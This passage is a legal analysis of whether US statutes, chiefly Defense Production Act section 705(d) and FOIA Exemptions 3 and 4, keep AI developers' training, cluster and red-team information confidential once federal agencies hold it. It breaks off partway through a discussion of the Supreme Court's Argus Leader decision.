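# Statutory confidentiality protections for AI information submitted to federal agencies

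## What AI developers report to federal agencies and how it could become public

Companies that develop advanced AI in the United States give federal agencies a good deal of unpublished information. The Commerce Department collected some of it through a compulsory survey in 2024. Companies also share information with government testers under voluntary agreements and with export officials in licence applications. Once an agency holds a document, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that opens federal agency records to the public. Other statutes keep business information secret, and which ones apply depends on what the information is and how the government obtained it.

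### What the information contains

Training details describe how a developer made a model: the data, the methods, and the amount of computation, which developers count in arithmetic operations. A report may also cover a model that the company has only planned. Rival developers would gain most from seeing training details, because they could simply read about a method that took another laboratory months of failed experiments to find. Foreign developers who cannot buy the best chips and have to get more out of fewer would benefit in the same way. The total amount of computation alone would reveal less, although it would help an outsider estimate what a model cost.

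Cluster records give the location and computing power of the large groups of networked machines on which companies train their models. Part of this is often public already, since large data centers are hard to hide and companies like to announce them. Outsiders are less likely to know which company is training a model in which building, or how much of the capacity is working. Competitors and investors could use the capacity figures to forecast a company's next model, while a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur would be more interested in the address.

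Safety and security results come largely from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The records may also describe how a company guards its model weights, the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. Criminals could use such records to find a working attack or a weak point in the defenses. But this is also the information in which the public can best claim an interest, because without it customers, researchers and legislators must rely on the developer's own account of whether its product is safe.

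### Mandatory reporting: the 2024 proposal

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President demand information from industry by regulation, subpoena or other means. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs industrial surveys and export controls, has mostly used this power for one-off studies of a single industry, as Bullock (2024) explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. One of these studies, in 1994, covered artificial intelligence.

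President Biden gave the Commerce Department a larger task in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The department was to make their developers report:

- ongoing or planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
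- the results of red-team tests, with any steps taken to improve on them;
- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the Commerce Department had collected initial responses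 from major developers and compute providers.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to report if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months: conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or developing a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that threshold speed would complete a 10^26-operation training run in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but real clusters run below their theoretical peak and would need longer. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds at the time.

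The process had two stages, and most of the sensitive material would have come in the second. A company would first email BIS a list of its qualifying activities for the next six months by a quarterly deadline (April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15). BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. BIS would have to ask about every topic the executive order listed for developers and could ask about others. A company that stopped qualifying would have had to confirm that it still didn't qualify for seven more quarters.

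BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under section 705(d), the DPA's secrecy clause. It also invited comments on how to collect and store the answers. Bullock found that Anthropic asked for steps to ensure secure handling, while OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit what the government could use it for. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself.

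The proposal was still unfinished when the administration changed. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the policy database AGORA, listed it as not final in November 2024. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the rule, on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since. The rescission did not by itself erase the answers to the 2024 survey, which remain agency records that someone could request for as long as BIS keeps them.

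### Voluntary channels and export licences

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The resulting records can therefore describe abilities that ordinary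 users never see. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

President Trump created a second voluntary channel on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, but it also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company would need another legal basis for a remedy. The White House finished the framework in August and kept it from the public, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and the nonprofit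 Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models (*Scoop*, 2026). Some statutes protect only information that a company volunteers, and how voluntary this arrangement is remains in dispute. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that other developers now cooperate under an implicit threat.

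Export licence applications are a third source of such information. A company that wants to ship controlled chips abroad tells BIS what it is selling, how much, to whom and for what use. For a large order of AI chips, these details effectively describe a future cluster. The rules have changed repeatedly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let providers in many countries exceed a cap on chips if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights. The Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft replacement that would have tied licensing to planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A new interim rule on chip exports followed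 in November, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

### How the information could get out

A FOIA request is the most orderly way for information held by an agency to become public, but the agency can also publish it. BIS's industry studies typically end in long assessments, and a careless summary of a field with so few companies could identify one of them. Information can also be published by accident. When BIS took comments on its 2024 proposal, it warned that it would post any file whose name did not begin with "BC" (business confidential) or "P" (public). It also advised companies to scan a paper copy of the public version, because faulty digital redaction could leave confidential text readable.

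Officials may also lawfully share a record with another agency, a congressional committee, a contractor or a court. Executive Order 14409 alone gives roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department. Each new recipient adds people who can read the record and another system to secure, which increases the chance that an insider will leak the information or that someone will hack a system holding it. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive model details together in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and the industry shares that concern. Secrecy statutes can deter or punish officials who leak, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in.

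### FOIA in outline

Any person, including a foreign citizen, a journalist or a rival company, may file a FOIA request without explaining why they want the record. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, although many requests take far longer. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court.

In court, the judge reviews the agency's decision to withhold records afresh, and the agency must prove that an exemption covers what it withheld. It usually does this with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must release any other parts it can reasonably separate. A company therefore cannot count on marking a report "confidential" to protect all of it.

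Congress wrote nine exemptions into the Act:

| Exemption | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information on national defense or foreign policy |
| 2 | An agency's internal personnel rules and practices |
| 3 | Information that another federal statute specifically shields from disclosure |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person |
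| 5 | Privileged memoranda and letters within or between agencies, such as drafts and legal advice |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, where release would cause one of several listed harms |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical information about wells |

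Exemptions 3 and 4 matter most for the information companies submit. Exemption 1 may cover some government assessments, since Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. A company's report is not classified just because it is sensitive.

### Permission to withhold and prohibition on disclosure

A FOIA exemption lets an agency withhold a record but does not, by itself, forbid the agency to release it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker had tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions do not give a company that supplied information a right to block its release.

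A prohibition on disclosure has to come from a law other than FOIA, such as Section 705(d) or the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets unless the law authorizes it. Both laws have exceptions, but an official who discloses information outside them acts unlawfully, which gives the company grounds to ask a court to block the release. Under FOIA's Exemption 3, an agency can also refuse a FOIA request if a statute forbids disclosure in sufficiently specific terms. An agency's promise of confidentiality offers weaker protection, because the agency cannot exempt itself from FOIA by contract.

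Suppose a developer gives an agency a test report showing that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a newspaper requests the report. If the law exempts the report from mandatory disclosure but doesn't prohibit the agency from releasing it, the agency may refuse the request, but it may also publish the report to warn the public or embarrass the company. The lack of a prohibition may hardly matter to a developer on good terms with the government, but it matters more to a company in Anthropic's position in 2026, when it was fighting the Defense Department in court while other parts of the government were testing its models.

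## The confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act

BIS relied on section 705(d) when it promised to keep AI developers' reports confidential. The clause forbids anyone to publish or disclose confidential information that the government collects under section 705. An agency might also cite the clause under Exemption 3 to refuse a FOIA request, but it may not qualify, because in 1978 a federal appeals court rejected an almost identical clause in an export law. Section 705 expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

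### The wording of the clause

Section 705(d), a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, applies to "information obtained under this section", which means information the government gets by using its powers under section 705(a). That section lets the President demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that he may also collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The government must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company that willfully fails to comply commits a crime.

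Whether the clause covers a document depends on how the government obtained it. Suppose a developer describes the same red-team test twice, once in answer to a BIS survey under section 705 and once in a report to CAISI under a voluntary agreement. The clause protects the survey answer but not the CAISI report.

Information obtained under section 705 becomes confidential if the President deems it confidential or if the submitter requests confidential treatment. The submitter doesn't have to show that the information is a trade secret or that its release would cause harm, and the clause sets no deadline for the request. Read literally, the clause could cover a company's whole submission, including facts the company had already announced.

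Companies that answer BIS surveys do not have to request confidentiality, because BIS deems all survey responses confidential under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 702.3. The same regulation gives the President's power to lift confidentiality to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. The Under Secretary heads BIS, so the official whose bureau collects the information also decides whether to release it.

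"Any person" who willfully violates the ban on publishing or disclosing commits an offense, so a contractor who processed survey answers for BIS could be liable, as an official could. It is less clear whether BIS "discloses" information by passing it to another agency. From 1953 to 1992, section 705 had an additional paragraph about information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run price controls during the Korean War. That paragraph banned disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress evidently knew how to forbid sharing between agencies, but it did not use those words in the general clause. The ban on publication should still apply to the agency that receives the information, because the government originally obtained it under section 705.

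The exception to the ban allows the President, or the Under Secretary in the case of BIS surveys, to release information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The DPA defines national defense to include military and energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the definition keeps expanding under administrations of both parties. An Under Secretary could probably justify publishing a developer's test results on biological weapons to warn hospitals and other laboratories. Publishing one company's training methods just to help its American rivals would be harder to justify. The clause does not require the official to warn the submitter first or to give written reasons.

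A violation of the clause carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company that refuses to answer a section 705 demand faces the same maximum. Only willful violations are crimes under the clause, so an employee who posts the wrong file by mistake does not commit one. Because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the DPA, an injured company cannot start a prosecution itself.

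### The Exemption 3 test

When Congress passed FOIA in 1966, Exemption 3 simply covered matters "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute", according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004). The Supreme Court read those words broadly in *FAA v. Robertson* (1975). The case concerned an aviation law under which officials withheld information if someone objected to its release and the officials judged that disclosure would harm the objector and was not required in the public interest. The Court held that this law qualified, even though it left officials broad discretion. Congress thought such laws let agencies withhold anything they liked, so in 1976 it amended Exemption 3 to overrule the decision.

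Since then, a secrecy statute has had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- it requires withholding "in such a manner as to leave no discretion on the issue";
- it establishes particular criteria for withholding;
- it refers to particular types of matters to be withheld.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 3, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also requires a statute to exempt matters from disclosure "on its face". The Endangered Species Act failed this test because it contains nothing about withholding information. Section 705(d) meets it because it expressly forbids disclosure.

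Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a statute enacted after that Act qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites the exemption. Section 705(d) contains no such citation, but it does not need one because it dates from 1950. Congress has extended the DPA several times since 2009, and a requester might argue that each extension re-enacted the clause. This argument is weak as long as Congress changes only the expiry date, which is in section 717. It would be stronger if Congress rewrote section 705, or let it lapse and then revived it.

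### Why section 705(d) might fail

The closest precedent is *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, a 1978 D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Robinson. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department when someone asked them to support a foreign boycott of a country friendly to the United States. The American Jewish Congress, an advocacy group, requested these reports under FOIA. The department refused under section 7(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1969. That section barred officials from disclosing information obtained under the Act if they deemed it confidential or the submitter had asked for confidential treatment, unless the agency head determined that withholding it was "contrary to the national interest".

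Except for the override's reference to the national interest, the export clause has nearly the same wording as section 705(d). The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because Congress first enacted the export clause in 1949 and passed the DPA a year later.

Robinson found that the export clause met none of the conditions in Exemption 3. It left the head of the agency discretion to release the information. In 1949 the House had voted down an amendment to make secrecy mandatory, by fewer than 20 votes. The clause also did not refer to particular types of matters, since it covered everything the department obtained under the Act. The department could demand any records "necessary or appropriate" for enforcement, and so could gather information that Congress had never thought about. Finally, Robinson saw no meaningful difference between the clause's "national interest" standard and the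 "public interest" standard that Congress had rejected after *Robertson*.

Much of this applies directly to section 705(d). Its override also leaves discretion, so the section does not qualify as an absolute ban. The section covers everything the government obtains under a power to collect what is "necessary or appropriate", and that power can reach any industry. Congress could not have had model weights or computing clusters in mind in 1950. The 2024 AI survey is a good example of the growth that worried Robinson, because an agency used an old, general power to collect a new kind of information.

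*Kreps* matters more than a decision from another circuit would, because FOIA lets requesters sue in Washington, D.C., wherever they live, and trial judges there must follow the D.C. Circuit.

### Why it might pass

The government's best argument is that "the interest of the national defense" is a more particular criterion than "the national interest". *Kreps* itself offers some support. When Congress amended Exemption 3, it gave the Atomic Energy Act as an example of a statute that would qualify. That Act lets officials release certain data only "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Robinson cited this approvingly because Congress had identified the harm that publicity could do.

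Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, an official considers whether publishing the data would endanger the country, whereas under section 705(d) the official considers whether withholding it would. The DPA clause makes information confidential at the submitter's request and sets a criterion only for exceptions. That may not satisfy Exemption 3, which calls for particular criteria "for withholding".

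The government could also cite the census laws, which protect everything that people report to the census. In *Seymour v. Barabba* (1977) the D.C. Circuit accepted this protection under Exemption 3, despite what it called "rather all-embracing language". A clause can therefore cover all the information collected under a law and still qualify under Exemption 3. But the census clause had no override, and Congress had considered the confidentiality of census data several times.

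The most helpful case on the override is the Ninth Circuit's *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987). Richard Lessner had asked for a list of companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department refused under a clause that protected information about export licence applications unless the Secretary of Commerce determined that its release was in the national interest. Lessner argued that the clause gave officials too much discretion. The court disagreed, because the clause made secrecy the default and allowed release only to further the national interest. The same reasoning would support section 705(d), which also makes secrecy the default and has, if anything, a narrower ground for release.

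The court also relied on two features of the licence clause that section 705(d) lacks. Congress had made clear when drafting the clause that it wanted to satisfy Exemption 3, and the clause covered a narrow class of information, since the department collected much other data under the same Act.

The history of that clause raises a further difficulty for the DPA. Congress wrote the clause in 1979, the year after *Kreps*. For information obtained up to June 30, 1980, Congress kept the old wording about deemed confidentiality and submitters' requests but added an express exemption from FOIA. For later information, it replaced the blanket protection with the narrower rule on licence applications. The House committee feared that the existing provisions might not satisfy Exemption 3, while the Senate committee believed that they already did. Congress settled the doubt for export records, but it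 has never added a FOIA exemption to the DPA's confidentiality clause, although it amended other parts of section 705 in 1992 and 2003.

A court in Washington would probably follow *Kreps* and hold that section 705(d) does not qualify. Courts elsewhere have more freedom, and judges disagreed on the question in the 1970s. In *Green v. Department of Commerce* (1977), a trial judge upheld the same export clause that the D.C. Circuit later rejected.

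### What the clause does without Exemption 3

If section 705(d) did not qualify under Exemption 3, BIS could still withhold confidential business information in the AI survey answers under Exemption 4. In a footnote to *Kreps*, Robinson explained that the export clause still barred officials from voluntarily releasing information that FOIA did not compel them to disclose.

On this reading, BIS would first have to check whether another exemption covered the requested record. If none did, FOIA would require release and section 705(d) could not prevent it. If Exemption 4 covered the record, section 705(d) would turn BIS's permission to withhold it into a duty, unless the Under Secretary made the national-defense determination. The clause therefore mainly protects a developer against the agency itself, and Exemption 4 is more dependable against requesters.

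### The Justice Department's list and the foreign-investment clause

The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), updated in July, lists the statutes in force that courts have accepted. Section 705(d) is not on the list. The omission proves little, because the list leaves out both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered. Section 705(d) is probably in the second group, since there seems to be no published ruling on whether it satisfies Exemption 3.

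Another part of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c), protects what companies file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The clause exempts the filings from disclosure under FOIA and bars anyone from making them public. It has exceptions for legal proceedings, for disclosure to Congress, for sharing with domestic and allied governments on national security grounds, and for information that the parties agree to disclose. It does not give any official a general power to publish a filing on the ground that publication would serve the national defense.

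| Clause | Information covered | When officials may make it public | Express FOIA exemption | Exemption 3 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705(d) | Anything obtained under section 705, if the President deems it confidential or the submitter asks | If withholding would be against the interest of the national defense | No | None found |
| Export Administration Act of 1969, section 7(c) | Anything obtained under that Act, if officials deemed it confidential or the submitter asked | If withholding would be against the national interest | No | Rejected in 1978 |
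| 1979 export clause, for information obtained after June 1980 | Information about licence applications | If release would be in the national interest | No, but Congress made its intent clear | Accepted in 1987 |
| DPA, foreign-investment clause | Filings with CFIUS | In legal proceedings, or if the parties consent | Yes | Accepted in 2021 |

Even for the foreign-investment clause, the Justice Department cites only one decision, an unpublished 2021 ruling by a federal trial court in South Carolina. But that clause's wording leaves much less room for dispute than section 705(d)'s. Congress could remove most of the doubt about section 705(d) by adding a similar FOIA exemption. Under the 2009 rule, the new exemption would have to cite Exemption 3 specifically.

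### When section 705 expires

Most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on foreign investment as permanent, but not section 705. Congress usually renews the Act in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

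Congress has recently extended the DPA for short periods. In November 2025 it extended the DPA to January 30, 2026, and the following month to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update. The current extension is part of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text (2026) has a section extending the DPA, alongside extensions of other programs to December 11, 2026. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gives December as the DPA's expiry.

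Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30, but lawmakers were discussing one that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). It would keep section 705 in force only if Congress again included a provision extending the DPA, since funding the agencies does not by itself renew the Act. A separate bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the DPA's expiry date by five years, according to CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

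### What a lapse would do to information already collected

Section 705(a) lets the President continue to obtain information for two years after the DPA ends, but section 705(d), which requires that information be kept confidential, has no matching provision. A submitter could argue that Congress cannot have meant to let the government demand business secrets for two more years with no duty to protect them. A requester could reply that Congress expressly preserved only the power to collect information. No court appears to have decided whether the confidentiality duty also continues.

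Two other provisions of the DPA preserve some rights and duties, but neither clearly covers old survey answers. Section 706 allows lawsuits and prosecutions after an authority ends if the right, liability or offense arose before then. The government could therefore prosecute an official who leaked an answer the day before a lapse. An official who leaked it the day after would have a stronger defense, although the company could claim that its right to confidentiality arose when it submitted the answer.

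The other provision, section 717(c), lets the government and its partners carry out any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" that they entered into before the lapse. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* discusses it in connection with defense orders. A developer might argue that BIS's promise of confidentiality is such a commitment. But Congress put the word "commitment" next to contracts, guarantees and the payment of funds, so a court might limit it to financial and supply arrangements.

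The FOIA cases on lapsed secrecy laws are divided. *Kreps* left the question open, although the export law in that case had lapsed for almost nine months. In *Hunt v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979), a trial court held that a qualifying statute must be in force when the requester files the request. By contrast, in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), usually called *Wisconsin Project*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Commerce Department's refusal to release export licence data, although the department's secrecy statute had expired by the time of the request. According to the Department of Justice guide, the court warned that an unduly strict reading of Exemption 3 would defeat Congress's intent.

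*Wisconsin Project* would be an uncertain precedent for AI survey answers. When the export statute lapsed, the President continued its rules by executive order, using emergency powers that Congress had given him. Congress also revived the statute while the case was pending. The court stressed that this framework was unique, and no court appears to have found an equivalent for section 705. The licence clause had also met the Exemption 3 test before it lapsed, whereas section 705(d) may not meet it even when in force.

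The AI survey answers have probably been through one lapse of the Act, in the autumn of 2025. There is no sign that BIS released any of them during that time. If the Act lapsed again, BIS could still use Exemption 4, which has no expiry date, to refuse requests for the answers. The main doubt would be whether section 705(d) still *required* BIS to keep them secret.

### Voluntary submissions and use within government

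Most of the information that AI developers now give the government comes through CAISI's testing agreements and the White House's framework for covered models. Neither depends on a demand under section 705, so section 705(d) does not cover what companies submit through them.

The words "or otherwise" in section 705(a) may allow the clause to cover information that BIS requests informally. If BIS stated that it was acting under section 705, the company would have a good claim to protection for its answer. A company that wants the clause to apply could therefore ask BIS to put its request in writing and cite the section. However, the request would then rest on a power backed by criminal penalties, and the company might find it harder to decline the next question.

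Section 705(d) bars publication and disclosure, but it does not limit officials to using information for the purpose for which they collected it. Section 705 does require the government to define that purpose before an inquiry begins. Congress could have restricted later use, as it did in the census laws, which bar officials from using what people report for anything except statistics.

BIS could therefore check a developer's survey answers about its computing clusters for breaches of export controls. If passing information to another agency does not count as disclosure, officials at other agencies could use the same answers when deciding whether to buy from the company or investigate it. OpenAI requested a limit on use in 2024, which BIS would have had to write into its rule.

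## FOIA Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and privileged or confidential", whether a company volunteered the information or had to supply it. For 45 years, courts usually protected business information that a company had been compelled to submit only if its release would do some harm, most often substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Since then, two appeals courts have read "commercial" strictly, and several courts have applied a separate harm requirement that Congress added to FOIA in 2016.

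### Trade secrets

In general business law, a trade secret can be almost any private information that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. The D.C. Circuit adopted a narrower definition for FOIA in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). Under that definition, a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must also relate directly to production. The Tenth Circuit adopted the same definition in 1990, reasoning that the broad definition would leave nothing for the rest of Exemption 4 to cover.

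According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts have accepted drug formulas, manufacturing processes and the blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935 as trade secrets. But in 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. By that logic, an AI developer's training methods are more likely to qualify as trade secrets than its models' test scores.

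An owner can also give up secrecy. In the aircraft case, an earlier owner of the blueprints had let the government lend or release them. The Tenth Circuit held that such permission ends protection. It still ruled for the agency, because the permission had since been withdrawn and the requester did not argue that the withdrawal came too late.

Agencies seldom need to prove that information is a trade secret, because Exemption 4's other category is much larger. It covers commercial or financial information that was obtained from a person and is privileged or confidential. Nearly all the litigation concerns this category, and the agency must prove each of its elements.

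### "Commercial or financial"

The word "commercial" describes the information, not the submitter, so a nonprofit can submit commercial information, and not everything a for-profit company submits is commercial. The word "financial" has caused less dispute and covers even an individual's personal finances.

In the D.C. Circuit case *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the plaintiff, a watchdog group, sought the Bureau of Prisons' records on buying pentobarbital, an execution drug. The Bureau withheld anything that could identify its suppliers, arguing that their names were commercial because protesters would harass the companies, causing them to lose business.

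Judge Pillard rejected this argument. Information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Harm to a business after release does not make information commercial. She pointed out that the exemptions for personal privacy and law enforcement expressly mention the consequences of release, while Exemption 4 does not. She objected that, on the Bureau's theory, an agency and a contractor could hide nearly anything from public criticism just by agreeing to keep it secret.

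The contractors' names stayed secret. Judge Sentelle, who agreed only with the result, had suggested asking whether the identity of a party to a contract can be commercial information. When the case returned to the trial court in 2024, Judge Friedrich held that it can. According to the Department of Justice's summary of her decision, *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ*, she found that the names revealed who was selling to the government, which is itself a commercial fact. The department still agreed to pay $65,266 in fees and expenses to settle the case, as Blutstein (2024) noted in *DOJ pays fees after wining Exemption 4 case*.

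The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, limited the word further in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). A news organization had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected. The courts tested the department's argument on five of these companies.

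Judge Johnstone held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The workforce reports met neither condition. Allied Universal, one of the five companies and the country's largest provider of security guards, sells guards' time by the hour, so the number of guards it employs affects how much it can sell. But the reports did not include wages, schedules or overhead costs, and the court found the connection to sales too indirect. The possibility that competitors might learn something useful from the reports did not make them commercial.

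The Labor Department did not ask for a rehearing and let the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass, according to NT Lakis' *Ninth Circuit Issues Mandate to Enforce Its Judgment*. In February 2026, the department released the reports of the five test companies and then 16,771 more, according to its letter to the requester, *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026).

Under these rulings, companies have a strong case that information about their products is commercial, even when it concerns the products' dangers. The D.C. Circuit had earlier treated safety data on medical devices and reports on safety problems at nuclear power plants as commercial, and Pillard endorsed both decisions. The Ninth Circuit also cited the medical device ruling with approval. The case is weaker for information about a company's resources, since a requester could compare a developer's computing capacity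 to Allied Universal's guards.

It is harder to predict whether a court will treat records of internal procedures as commercial. In January 2021 a trial judge in Washington held that a report on a bank's controls against money laundering was commercial. Three weeks later a judge in New York declined to find that information about Volkswagen's compliance program was commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to information such as sales or marketing. A company that describes its safety procedures to an agency might therefore want to explain how those procedures relate to what it sells.

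### "Obtained from a person"

A "person" can be an individual, a company, a state government, a Native American tribe or a foreign government agency, but not a U.S. federal agency. The information does not have to be about the person who supplied it. If a cloud provider reported on its customers, for example, the exemption could protect the customers' business information too.

Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generated itself. An agency cannot lose the exemption merely by copying a company's figures into its own memo, but its own analysis may fall outside. Courts have drawn the line in different places, as these examples from the Department of Justice guide show:

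| Record | Obtained from a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio that an agency calculated from employers' figures (2000) | Yes | The employers supplied the components |
| Federal inspectors' observations of raisins at a company's plant (2004) | Yes | The observations rested directly on the company's product |
| Aviation officials' comments on an aircraft manufacturer's information (2021) | Yes | Readers could work out the manufacturer's information from the comments |
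| Government tests of hearing aids (1969) | No | The government had obtained only the hearing aids and produced the data itself |
| An agency's audit analysis (1999) | No | It did more than summarize what outsiders had supplied |
| Contract terms that an agency negotiated (2016) | No | The government had helped to set them |

The raisin and hearing aid rulings are hard to reconcile, because in both cases government staff examined a private company's product. One possible difference is that the hearing aid tests relied more on the government's own equipment and expertise. How courts treat government testing is important for a body like CAISI, which tests developers' models as well as collecting their reports.

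Exemption 5 covers some of what Exemption 4 misses. It includes a limited privilege for confidential commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract. This privilege would not obviously extend to a test of a company's AI model when the government isn't buying anything.

### How courts used to define "confidential"

FOIA does not define "confidential". In the earliest decisions, courts asked whether the government had promised secrecy or whether the submitter normally kept the information private. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit replaced these tests with one based on harm. Information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Later courts also treated information as confidential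 if its release would make a government program less effective.

The D.C. Circuit reconsidered the *National Parks* test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a dispute over nuclear safety reports that the industry had volunteered. The court kept the test for information that companies had to provide. For volunteered information, the agency only had to show that the company did not customarily release it to the public. A company could therefore get more protection for a voluntary report than for the same facts in a mandatory one.

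### What the Supreme Court decided

*Argus Leader* began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all stores that accepted food stamps, and for how much each store had redeemed in each of five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the redemption figures, citing Exemptions 3 and 4. The trial judge accepted the Exemption 3 claim, but an appeals court held in 2014 that the secrecy statute the department relied on for that claim did not cover the figures.

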